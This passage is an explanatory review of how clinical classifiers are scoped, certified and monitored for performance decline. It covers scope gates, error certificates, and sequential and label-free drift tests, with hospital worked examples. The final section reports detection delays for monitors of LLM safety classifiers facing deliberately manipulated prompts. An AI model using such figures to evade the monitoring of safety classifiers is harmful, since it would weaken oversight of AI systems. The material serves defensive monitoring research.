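One remedy is to make accuracy more equal across groups before letting the classifier abstain. When researchers trained classifiers with group DRO, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as the classifiers abstained more, but the training required a group label for every case. A Stanford AI Lab article about the research suggests developing confidence scores that are equally reliable across groups. The two common scores the researchers tested were both too high for the classifiers' mistakes in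 the worst groups.

A network therefore still has to choose which sites use the classifier, even if the classifier can abstain on individual cases. At Stanford, where Chapagai and colleagues' classifier missed almost every case of edema, a stricter confidence threshold could remove the uncertain predictions but leave the misses made with high confidence.

### A separate estimate of scope compliance

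An *uncertainty wrapper* is software that surrounds a classifier and estimates the probability that each output is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced it for recognising traffic signs. The wrapper distinguishes between errors caused by the model's general limitations, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains how the parts work. A decision tree divides the scope into regions by factors that affect quality, such as rain or darkness for a camera. The wrapper then uses labelled cases to make a cautious estimate of each region's error rate. A separate scope model estimates the probability that a case is out of scope, perhaps by comparing a car's GPS position with a permitted area. A clear photograph of a foreign road sign could thus score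 well for quality but badly for scope, and a single confidence score might hide the scope problem.

In the medical study, Jöckel and colleagues used the wrapper with classifiers that identify types of blood cell, and it improved the error estimates for some types. They did not build a scope model, because all 100 blood donors were healthy and every sample was in scope. A hospital would want to know how such a model handles samples from sick patients.

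Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how scope affects a safety claim. Let q be the classifier's failure rate in scope and s the share of cases that are out of scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume the classifier always fails there:

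$$\text{overall failure rate} \le q(1-s) + s.$$

In their example, a car must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs, and the classifier is meant only for German roads. If 0.05% of uses are out of scope, the classifier can miss only about 0.15% in scope. Suppose half of the out-of-scope uses occur abroad and a GPS check catches 99% of those. The check then catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, and the permitted miss rate in scope rises to about 0.175%.

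Kläs and colleagues would not give a similarity score the same credit, though they still recommend it as a last line of defence. Developers have enough in-scope cases to measure how often the score wrongly rejects them, but without a representative sample of out-of-scope cases, they can't measure how often it catches those in general. A network that has excluded a known hospital, such as E, can at least run the gate on that hospital's old cases and count how many get through, but this doesn't measure how well the gate would catch cases from a hospital that nobody thought of.

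### A gate with numbers

Let π be the share of arriving cases that are out of scope, d the share of those that the gate catches, and r the share of in-scope cases that it wrongly rejects. The out-of-scope share of the accepted cases is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-r)}.$$

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive at the reading centre and 300 are from Hospital E. The network can check the hospital code, which catches 99% of E's cases and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the others, or it can use a similarity score, which catches 70% and wrongly rejects 5%. The table also shows what happens if E's share of arrivals rises to 20%.

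| Check | E's share of arrivals | E's cases accepted | In-scope cases rejected | E's share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital code | 3% | 3 | 10 | 0.03% |
| Similarity score | 3% | 90 | 485 | 0.97% |
| Hospital code | 20% | 20 | 8 | 0.25% |
| Similarity score | 20% | 600 | 400 | 7.3% |

The gate's error rates are the same in the last two rows as in the first two, but the mix of arriving cases is different, and E's share of accepted cases is about eight times as high. A gate with a good record can therefore start letting through many out-of-scope cases if a new source of them appears.

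With E at 3% of arrivals, the similarity score also does more harm than good on average, because seven in ten of the cases it rejects are in scope. The classifier is right for 91.6% of in-scope patients, while the fallback is worth 0.75 of a correct decision per case. Rejecting 485 in-scope cases therefore loses the equivalent of about 81 correct decisions, and rejecting 210 of E's cases gains only about 15. The hospital code gains about 21 correct decisions and loses fewer than 2.

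The similarity score does more good than harm here only if the classifier would be right for less than about 37% of the out-of-scope cases. That could well be true of images from an unknown machine, and catching those is the better reason to use the score. Rejecting in-scope cases that look unusual would also do less harm if the classifier tends to get them wrong. The network could use the hospital code to exclude E and set the similarity threshold to reject only very strange images.

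### Certificates for the accepted cases

A developer may want to guarantee the error rate among the cases that a gate accepts. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how many labels this takes. Suppose the classifier makes k errors on n accepted test cases. To certify that the true error rate is below α, with at most a probability δ of certifying any group wrongly, the developer checks for each of J groups whether

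$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le k\big) \le \delta/J.$$

In other words, so few errors would have to be very unlikely if the true rate were as high as α.

With a limit of 10% errors, δ = 0.05 and a true error rate of 5%, a developer needs 179 accepted cases for an 80% chance of certifying one group. Certifying 50 groups takes 450 cases per group, because the test for each group has to be stricter. If the true error rate is 9%, that rises to 13,407 cases per group. Certifying many hospitals separately is therefore practical for a network only if their error rates are well below the limit.

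A single certificate for all accepted cases is easier to obtain, but the classifier may still fail on one group of them. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested systems that list possible diagnoses for a skin lesion and defer cases unlike their reference images. On accepted images from a different collection, one existing method's list included the true diagnosis 96.4% of the time overall, but only 77.0% of the time for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. Akhtar and Tanveer raised the latter to 97.0% by setting separate thresholds for diagnoses with poor results in validation. They do not guarantee that deferral will work on the new collection, because they calibrated it on the old one.

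A certificate is valid only for the distribution that supplied its test cases. Priye and colleagues tested this on requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were out of scope because they matched none of its functions. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, accuracy among accepted requests fell to 75.3%, below the certified 90%. Giving out-of-scope test cases more weight, based on the exact change in frequencies, raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the assistant then handled only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, accuracy was 86.7% and the assistant handled 68.7% of requests.

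Reweighting can't repair a certificate after concept shift, which Priye and colleagues simulated by turning some confident correct answers into errors. At 5% severity, recertifying with fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, they could not certify any threshold, so every request would have gone to the fallback.

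## Monitoring accuracy in scope when labels are available

No certificate holds under concept shift, so a hospital network has to keep labelling some cases after it starts using a classifier. The written scope determines what the network should compare those cases with and when it should raise an alarm.

### What to monitor

The reference data should come only from distributions in scope. Suppose the Swiss programme stopped using its classifier on Philips images but kept 83.8%, the sensitivity measured on all three machines, as its baseline. Sensitivity on the Siemens and GE machines could then fall from 90.5% to 84% without looking like a decline.

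Each site in scope needs its own alarm, and the accuracy promised there determines how large a drop the programme can tolerate. A breach occurs when an image from outside the boundary reaches the classifier, so a Philips image counts even if the classifier gets it right. A rise in the average age of women on the Siemens machine isn't a breach as long as they are all within the permitted age range.

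Staff therefore use a monitor to answer three questions:

1. Are the cases that reach the classifier still in scope? Staff can check this from recorded attributes and the gate's log, without labels.
2. Is accuracy holding at each site? This takes labels.
3. Has the mix of sites changed? Staff only have to count cases.

Counting how often an algorithm runs can reveal problems. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get an alert when images arrive from a new scanner model or when a setting is outside the range seen before. One algorithm's weekly number of runs dropped to zero because the text description attached to its images had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised them.

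Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from new CT scanners. The team traced the failures to large images and thin slices, and changed the routing rules to exclude both while it developed a new model. Staff could easily spot these failures because the algorithm produced no output. Someone would have had to compare the algorithm's outlines with correct ones to find any that were plausible but wrong.

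### Why one overall figure fails

In the five-hospital example, Hospital C has 20% of the cases. If its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the network's average falls by about 1 point, and a rise of 2.5 points at Hospital A, which has twice as many patients, would cancel that fall. Detecting a 1-point fall in the average takes more than 4,500 labels, while detecting the 5-point fall at C takes about 253 labels, all from C. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, likewise warns that failures often occur in small parts of the data and don't show up in global measures.

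The average can also fall when nothing is wrong with the classifier. If half of A's patients moved to Hospital D, where accuracy is 0.81 compared with 0.94 at A, the average over the four hospitals in scope would drop by about 2.7 points even if accuracy at each hospital stayed the same. Staff who saw only the average might retrain a model that hadn't changed instead of checking whether D can handle so many more patients.

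### How many labels each hospital needs

Suppose accuracy at a hospital was p₀ and the network wants to know if it has fallen to p₁. For a single test, the number of labels needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Setting z_α = 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still p₀, and z_β = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to p₁. The network labels 1,000 cases a month in proportion to each hospital's volume. About 30 of them come from Hospital E, which is out of scope, and are used in checking the fallback.

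| Hospital | Labels per month | Fall to detect | Labels needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.94 to 0.89 | 172 | 2 weeks |
| B | 300 | 0.92 to 0.87 | 213 | 3 weeks |
| C | 200 | 0.90 to 0.85 | 253 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| D | 70 | 0.81 to 0.76 | 404 | 6 months |

D supplies the fewest labels, but detecting a fall in accuracy takes the most labels there, because D's accuracy is closest to 50% and the number of errors in a sample varies more near 50%. If D sees 7,000 patients a year, a 5-point fall would cause about 170 extra wrong answers before the network had enough labels to detect it.

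The network can shorten the wait by dividing labels among the hospitals according to how many each one needs instead of by patient volume. The four hospitals need 1,042 labels in total, so 1,000 a month is almost enough to test every hospital monthly. Hospital D sees about 580 patients a month, enough to supply the 404 labels it needs.

Reallocating labels doesn't help a clinic with very few patients. A clinic with D's accuracy and 20 patients a month would need about 20 months to supply 404 labels, even if the network labelled every case. The network could aim to detect only a 10-point fall, which takes about 106 labels, or just over five months. It could also pool the clinic with similar ones, but then a fall at one clinic could go unnoticed.

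If neither option is acceptable, the network can't support a claim about accuracy at the clinic, so the clinic is a candidate for exclusion unless the fallback there is poor.

### Checking every month without constant false alarms

These calculations assume that staff test once, after collecting a fixed number of labels. If they test a fresh sample every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a hospital has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Across four hospitals, the chance is 91%. Retesting all the labels collected so far each month, instead of a fresh sample, makes successive results more alike, but staff who keep testing will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

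One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, find that this makes real declines harder to detect. In one version, the first check gets about 3% and the twelfth only 0.02%. The correction does not account for the fact that the checks share most of their data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a *time-uniform confidence bound*, which is valid at every moment simultaneously. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt, and bets on each new case that the classifier's error rate is above 10%. If the true rate is 10% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that she ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty. If she reaches £20, staff can conclude that the error rate is above 10%, however often they have looked. They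 can repeat the game for other rates, and the smallest rate that the gambler has not ruled out is a lower bound on the error rate.

Their full test works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerated increase ε.
2. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original error rate.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a time-uniform lower bound Lₜ on the error rate in use.
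4. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

If the two bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A network with four hospitals can limit each hospital's test to a quarter of that, or 1.25%. The network needs more labels to detect a small decline than it would with a single test with a fixed sample size, but it can stop early if the decline is large.

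Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the several distortions they tried, only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, though people would probably find the shifted images the easiest to read. As intended, the test did not flag visible but harmless changes. But the distortions were artificial, and the researchers had a correct label for every image.

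### Setting the threshold

A small reference sample can make this test too lenient. D's original accuracy of 0.81 came from 140 cases, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.255, compared with an estimate of 0.19. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm goes off only when there is strong evidence that accuracy is below about 0.695. By then the fallback, worth 0.75, would have been the better choice for some time.

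Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed threshold, which suits a scope with a promised minimum accuracy. The network could raise an alarm at D once it is confident that accuracy is below 0.75. If there is no alarm, the network may just have too few labels, so it should also report the confidence interval. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test isn't designed to detect a 5-point fall, so the network has to set a lower tolerance to detect one.

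The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can delay the alarm when accuracy drifts. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and then jumps to 20%. The average doesn't pass 15% until another 1,000 labels have arrived, which takes five months at Hospital C. The network can avoid this delay by starting a new test every month and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. This weakens the guarantee. With a 5% allowance for each test, it ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

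### What the test assumes

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the loss has a maximum, which is true of the error rate, and that cases are independent. Several scans of the same patient would not be independent. Labels may arrive late, and the distribution may keep changing if the network uses a version of the bound designed for this.

The labelled cases must also represent all the cases that the classifier handles. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) points out that time-uniform tests account for repeated checks of the results but do not correct for biased selection or missing groups. If Hospital D labels only the cases that its doctors find interesting, more labels will make the network more confident in a wrong accuracy estimate.

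### When the classifier changes its own labels

For example, a model might predict which patients on a ward will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and 40% of its alerts are correct. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 80 cases. Only 60 patients deteriorate, 40 of whom the model had flagged. Sensitivity calculated from the records is now 67%, and only 20% of alerts appear correct, although the model is as good as before.

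Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. The bias grows as treatment becomes more successful. A network that excludes the hospital with the lowest measured accuracy could therefore withdraw the model from the hospital whose doctors use it best.

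Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating c, the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model causes. If A means that the model raised an alert and D that the patient deteriorated, then

$$\text{true share of correct alerts} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{c}{P(A)}.$$

In the example, the model reduces deterioration from 10% to 6% of patients, so c = −0.04. The observed share of correct alerts is 0.20 and the model flags 20% of patients, so the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40, as it should be.

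In practice, the network has to estimate c from the effect of the treatment, using records of patients whom doctors chose to treat. The network can't test whether it has accounted for every reason behind those choices. The method also requires yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient, and a model that influences care only through its alerts. Under that last assumption, the share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, and in the example it is 97.5% both before and after treatment. But this share isn't a very sensitive measure, since a model that flagged nobody would score 90%.

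A more direct solution is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put the patients at risk once alerts are part of normal care. The objection is weaker when a model is new and nobody knows whether its alerts help.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that restricts ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A patient given a 9% chance is refused ECMO and dies, and the death counts as evidence that the model was right. Measured accuracy may therefore hold steady while the model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*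 adds that if a model becomes worse at ranking patients after deployment, this can even be a sign of benefit.

### When only flagged cases get checked

A classifier that detects existing disease avoids part of this problem, because treatment doesn't change whether a mammogram showed cancer. But doctors look for cancer mainly in the women the classifier flags, which causes an error called *verification bias*.

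*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients who have a biopsy, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 58%.

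If the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease. Sensitivity is then only 57%, and specificity is 91%. The correction depends heavily on the five cases found among patients with normal scans. If doctors had found three, the corrected sensitivity would be 69%, and with eight it would be 45%.

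The patients may not be typical, either. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases where doctors decide whom to test based partly on information the model doesn't have. If they order biopsies for patients who have normal scans but worrying symptoms, the correction will overestimate how many cancers the scans missed.

The network can avoid guessing by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. If it checks every flagged case and one in twenty unflagged cases, each unflagged case it checks counts as twenty. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses similar weights to correct for labels that were not chosen at random.

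Some checks are too invasive to perform on randomly chosen patients. A hospital can't order biopsies for healthy women to test its software, but it can ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of unflagged mammograms, and it can count the cancers that appear later.

### What happens to systems in use

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their cut-offs. Kopanitsa measured the c-statistic and the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

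| What the system predicts | c-statistic, before use | c-statistic, after 6 months | Slope, before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis, mainly from laboratory tests | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

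All four systems got worse. In the first six months, the c-statistics of the intensive-care and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only how well these systems ranked patients would have missed the early decline. If doctors act on the predicted risk, the monitor should use a loss that penalises wrong probabilities, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The Brier score also works with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

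Some of the first drop could be due to optimistic testing before deployment, but the continued fall in the slopes afterwards is harder to explain. The two systems whose slopes fell most sharply are the ones that prompt action on the wards, so their alerts may have changed the outcomes used to judge them. Kopanitsa acknowledged this possibility but did not adjust for it. The overall rates of the two outcomes changed little, so successful treatment is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

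Decline was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in patients' demographics, but the data problems may not have caused it. The study covers only four systems at one organisation and excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted. It is good evidence that an unchanged model can deteriorate within two years, but we can't tell from it how often this happens or whether some sites do worse than others.

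There is little wider evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development. It found 1,214 records, about half of them duplicates, and only 18 studies met its criteria. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and the evidence came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology. One model's performance stayed stable even though clinical conditions changed. Its developers had withheld its output from doctors, so the output could not have affected the labels.

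El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search company or regulatory reports, and they considered only studies in English. The included studies vary too much to give a rate of decline. They also provide almost no trial evidence on whether monitoring makes patients safer, so the case for monitoring depends mainly on the examples of decline and on the statistical argument.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which only 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. In interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a fairly common approach was to compare the software's results with radiologists' reports. This provides labels with little extra work and includes cases the software didn't flag, but the comparison is independent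 only if the radiologist wrote the report before seeing the software's result.

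## Monitoring when labels are late or missing

A hospital may not learn for a year or more that it missed a cancer on a mammogram, and an online retailer may wait as long to learn which new customers have left. Until these labels arrive, staff can examine only the inputs and the classifier's outputs.

### What the inputs cannot show

Suppose a classifier uses patients' age, temperature and medical history to predict whether a standard antibiotic will cure their infection. Each month it predicts a cure for 800 of 1,000 patients, and it is wrong about 40 of them because their bacteria are resistant. Then a resistant strain spreads among the same kinds of patients. The classifier receives the same mix of inputs and still predicts a cure for 800 patients with the same confidence, but it is now wrong about 200 of them.

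No monitor can detect this change without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the argument. A label-free monitor calculates a statistic T(X) from the inputs X, either directly or through the classifier's scores, which depend only on the inputs. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), whatever happens to P(Y|X). Collecting more unlabelled cases or choosing a different statistic therefore doesn't help.

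*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) simulates such a change for models that make predictions from tables of data, by swapping the labels according to a fixed scheme and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the monitor distinguished changed from unchanged batches no better than it did when there was no shift (the c-statistics were within 0.03 of each other).

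Many real changes in P(Y|X) also change the inputs a little, so a monitor that doesn't use labels may detect them. But *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) points out that if each case has many measurements, there may be too few cases to detect even the changes in inputs that matter. Inferring accuracy without labels requires an assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs.

### Alarms over harmless changes

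The simplest label-free monitor tests whether new inputs follow the same distribution as the reference data. With enough cases, it will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises from 60 to 61, with a standard deviation of 15 years. With 100 patients each in the reference and new data, the difference is about half a standard error, and the test will usually miss it. With 10,000 in each, the difference is nearly five standard errors, and the test will almost certainly raise an alarm, though the classifier may be just as accurate at 61 as at 60. Testing many input variables separately, or repeating the test every month, adds to the false alarms.

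In *When to Trust a PFN*, changing the proportions of the classes hardly affected accuracy, but the monitor raised an alarm wherever the change altered the inputs enough. Someone has to investigate each of these alarms, and staff who repeatedly find nothing wrong will probably check later alarms less carefully, including any caused by a real problem.

### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test for a fall in estimated accuracy instead of a change in inputs. Their method has four steps:

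1. Take labelled cases from the original distribution that nobody has used to train or test the classifier. For each case, calculate 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest probability and how evenly it spreads probability over the categories.
2. Fit a logistic regression that uses the signals to estimate the probability that the classifier is right.
3. Average these probabilities over the original test cases and over the new, unlabelled cases. The two averages, μ_test and μ_new, are estimates of accuracy.
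4. Choose a margin m, the largest acceptable fall, and test the hypothesis that μ_new < μ_test − m. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for labelled data raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence of harm, so when data are scarce it may stay silent, just as it would if the classifier were doing well. The suitability filter instead returns an inconclusive verdict when data are scarce. That suits an operator who has promised a certain accuracy and has to show that the classifier still achieves it. The filter also reverses the usual meaning of "false positive", which here is declaring a classifier suitable when its accuracy has fallen too far.

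Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite photographs, microscope images of cells and online comments. They set the margin to zero and allowed a 5% false-positive rate.

| New data | Correct verdicts | Excessive falls declared suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs, original distribution | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite photographs, shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, original distribution | 100% | 0% |
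| Cell images, shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, grouped by the identities they mention | 93.3% | 0.2% |

Accuracy on the satellite photographs fell by at least 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter did not declare the classifier suitable in any of those 8,400. This is an excellent result, but the experiments reuse 46 batches of photographs, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

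The drawback was that many verdicts were inconclusive. With a margin of zero, a classifier whose accuracy hasn't changed should pass only about one time in twenty, and the filter passed every batch only when accuracy had risen by more than 6 points. A hospital would therefore have to choose a margin well above zero.

The method assumes that the estimated probabilities of being right remain accurate on the new data. If a neural network relies on chest drains instead of fluid around the lungs, for example, the filter would probably overestimate the network's accuracy at a hospital that uses few drains. Pouget and colleagues say their method addresses only covariate shift, and it would miss the resistant strain completely.

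They suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the new site, though the experiments did not use this correction. Suppose estimated and true accuracy are both 90% on the test data, but at the new site estimated accuracy is 85% and true accuracy is 80%. With a margin of 6 points, the filter could pass the classifier, because the estimated fall is only 5 points. Subtracting the 5-point overestimate leaves a margin of 1 point, and the classifier no longer passes. A hospital with such a sample could also measure accuracy directly, so the correction is mainly useful for later batches without labels. Even then, it works only while the overestimate stays about the same.

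### Disagreement among plausible models

Several models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers in unfamiliar cases. If such models contradict the classifier unusually often on a new batch, the training data provide little reason to trust its answers there. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a monitor called D3M:

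1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores. The classifier's answer for case i, ȳᵢ, comes from the average prediction.
2. Draw a batch of m in-scope cases that were not in the training data. They don't need labels. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the last layer, and record the largest share of cases on which any set k differs from the classifier:

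$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}.$$

3. Repeat the second step for 1,000 batches to find out how much φ normally varies.
4. Calculate φ for m new cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the 90th percentile of the earlier values. If the distribution hasn't changed, this should happen about 10% of the time.

The hospital doesn't have to keep the training data, which privacy rules may forbid. But D3M needs a classifier with this kind of last layer, so the hospital probably couldn't add it to a product it had already bought.

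Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The first applied a model trained on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second used newly collected everyday photographs, and the third used lymph node images from a new hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, by the number of new cases in the batch.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
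|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Lymph-node images | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

An older disagreement method, Detectron, did better on the first two shifts with 50 cases (82% and 83%), but it needs the training data and further training during use.

These detection rates are optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on in-scope data, and repeated runs until ten qualified. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shift being tested. A hospital could check the false-alarm rate in advance, but it couldn't tune the monitor to a shift that hasn't happened yet. The results also varied widely between runs. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

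A further test used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell markedly once that share was large, and D3M and the other monitors detected the change. (A scope statement with an age limit would have detected it without any statistics.)

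D3M's theory assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, so D3M can't detect the resistant strain either. If the assumption holds and accuracy falls, the true rule, which is itself an accurate model, must disagree with the classifier more than before.

The converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, has weaker support. Nguyen and colleagues' proof of it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. No real shift can satisfy this condition, because the probability of any event, including disagreement, can change by at most that distance. A separate proof limits false alarms only for shifts that don't increase disagreement. The case that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore depends on experiments, chiefly the one with later hospital records.

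### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid assumptions about the shift by using a few true labels. In their experiments, one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones arrive at each time step. A second model predicts labels for all 16, and the classifier's error rate is estimated as

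$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde R_U + \big(R_L - \eta\,\tilde R_L\big).$$

R̃_U is the classifier's error rate on the unlabelled cases, measured against the predicted labels. R_L is its true error rate on the labelled cases, and R̃_L is its error rate on those cases measured against the predicted labels. The term in brackets corrects for the second model's mistakes. The weight η is set from past data and is lower when the predicted labels have been unreliable.

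Suppose η = 1 and there are 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled cases. The predicted labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases and 14% on the labelled cases, but the true rate on the labelled cases is 18%. The estimated error rate is 12 + (18 − 14) = 16%. If the second model misjudged the classifier in only four of the labelled cases, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 when using the labelled cases alone.

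The monitor then uses this estimate in the same kind of sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas use with labels alone. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, because poor predictions only delay the alarm. But the labelled cases must be a random sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. The method is designed for scarce labels and is much less useful if every label takes a year to arrive.

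In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs. The error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800, while a label-free monitor raised none during the experiment. In another, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only test at about step 530. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

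False alarms in the question-answering task stayed below the 15% target throughout. But the experiments generally allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm.

Since each step uses one true label, the method saved about 40 labels in the first experiment and 30 in the second. At Hospital D, which labels 70 cases a month, saving 40 labels would make an alarm come a little over two weeks earlier. The method is useful if a good second model is already available, but the hospital still needs a steady supply of labels.

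### Score changes in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers judge whether a message to a language model is harmful, and the true labels seldom arrive promptly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a label-free monitor on four such classifiers with five kinds of changed traffic. Each of the 800 simulated streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

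The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams that contained a change. In 694 of them (86.8%), it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. The next table gives the average number of new prompts before an alarm in the 694 valid runs, for three of the five kinds of traffic.

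| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Deliberately manipulated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.7 |

The monitor's fastest and slowest results were both with DeBERTa, on paraphrased and manipulated prompts respectively. An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will apply to another. The size of this effect is less clear, because the combination of classifier and shift explained 19% of the variation in delay among the valid runs, but only 2–3% when Leong filled in values for the excluded ones. With the same reference scores, the KS test had a shorter average delay than a test based on betting in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and shift, and a longer one in the other 4.

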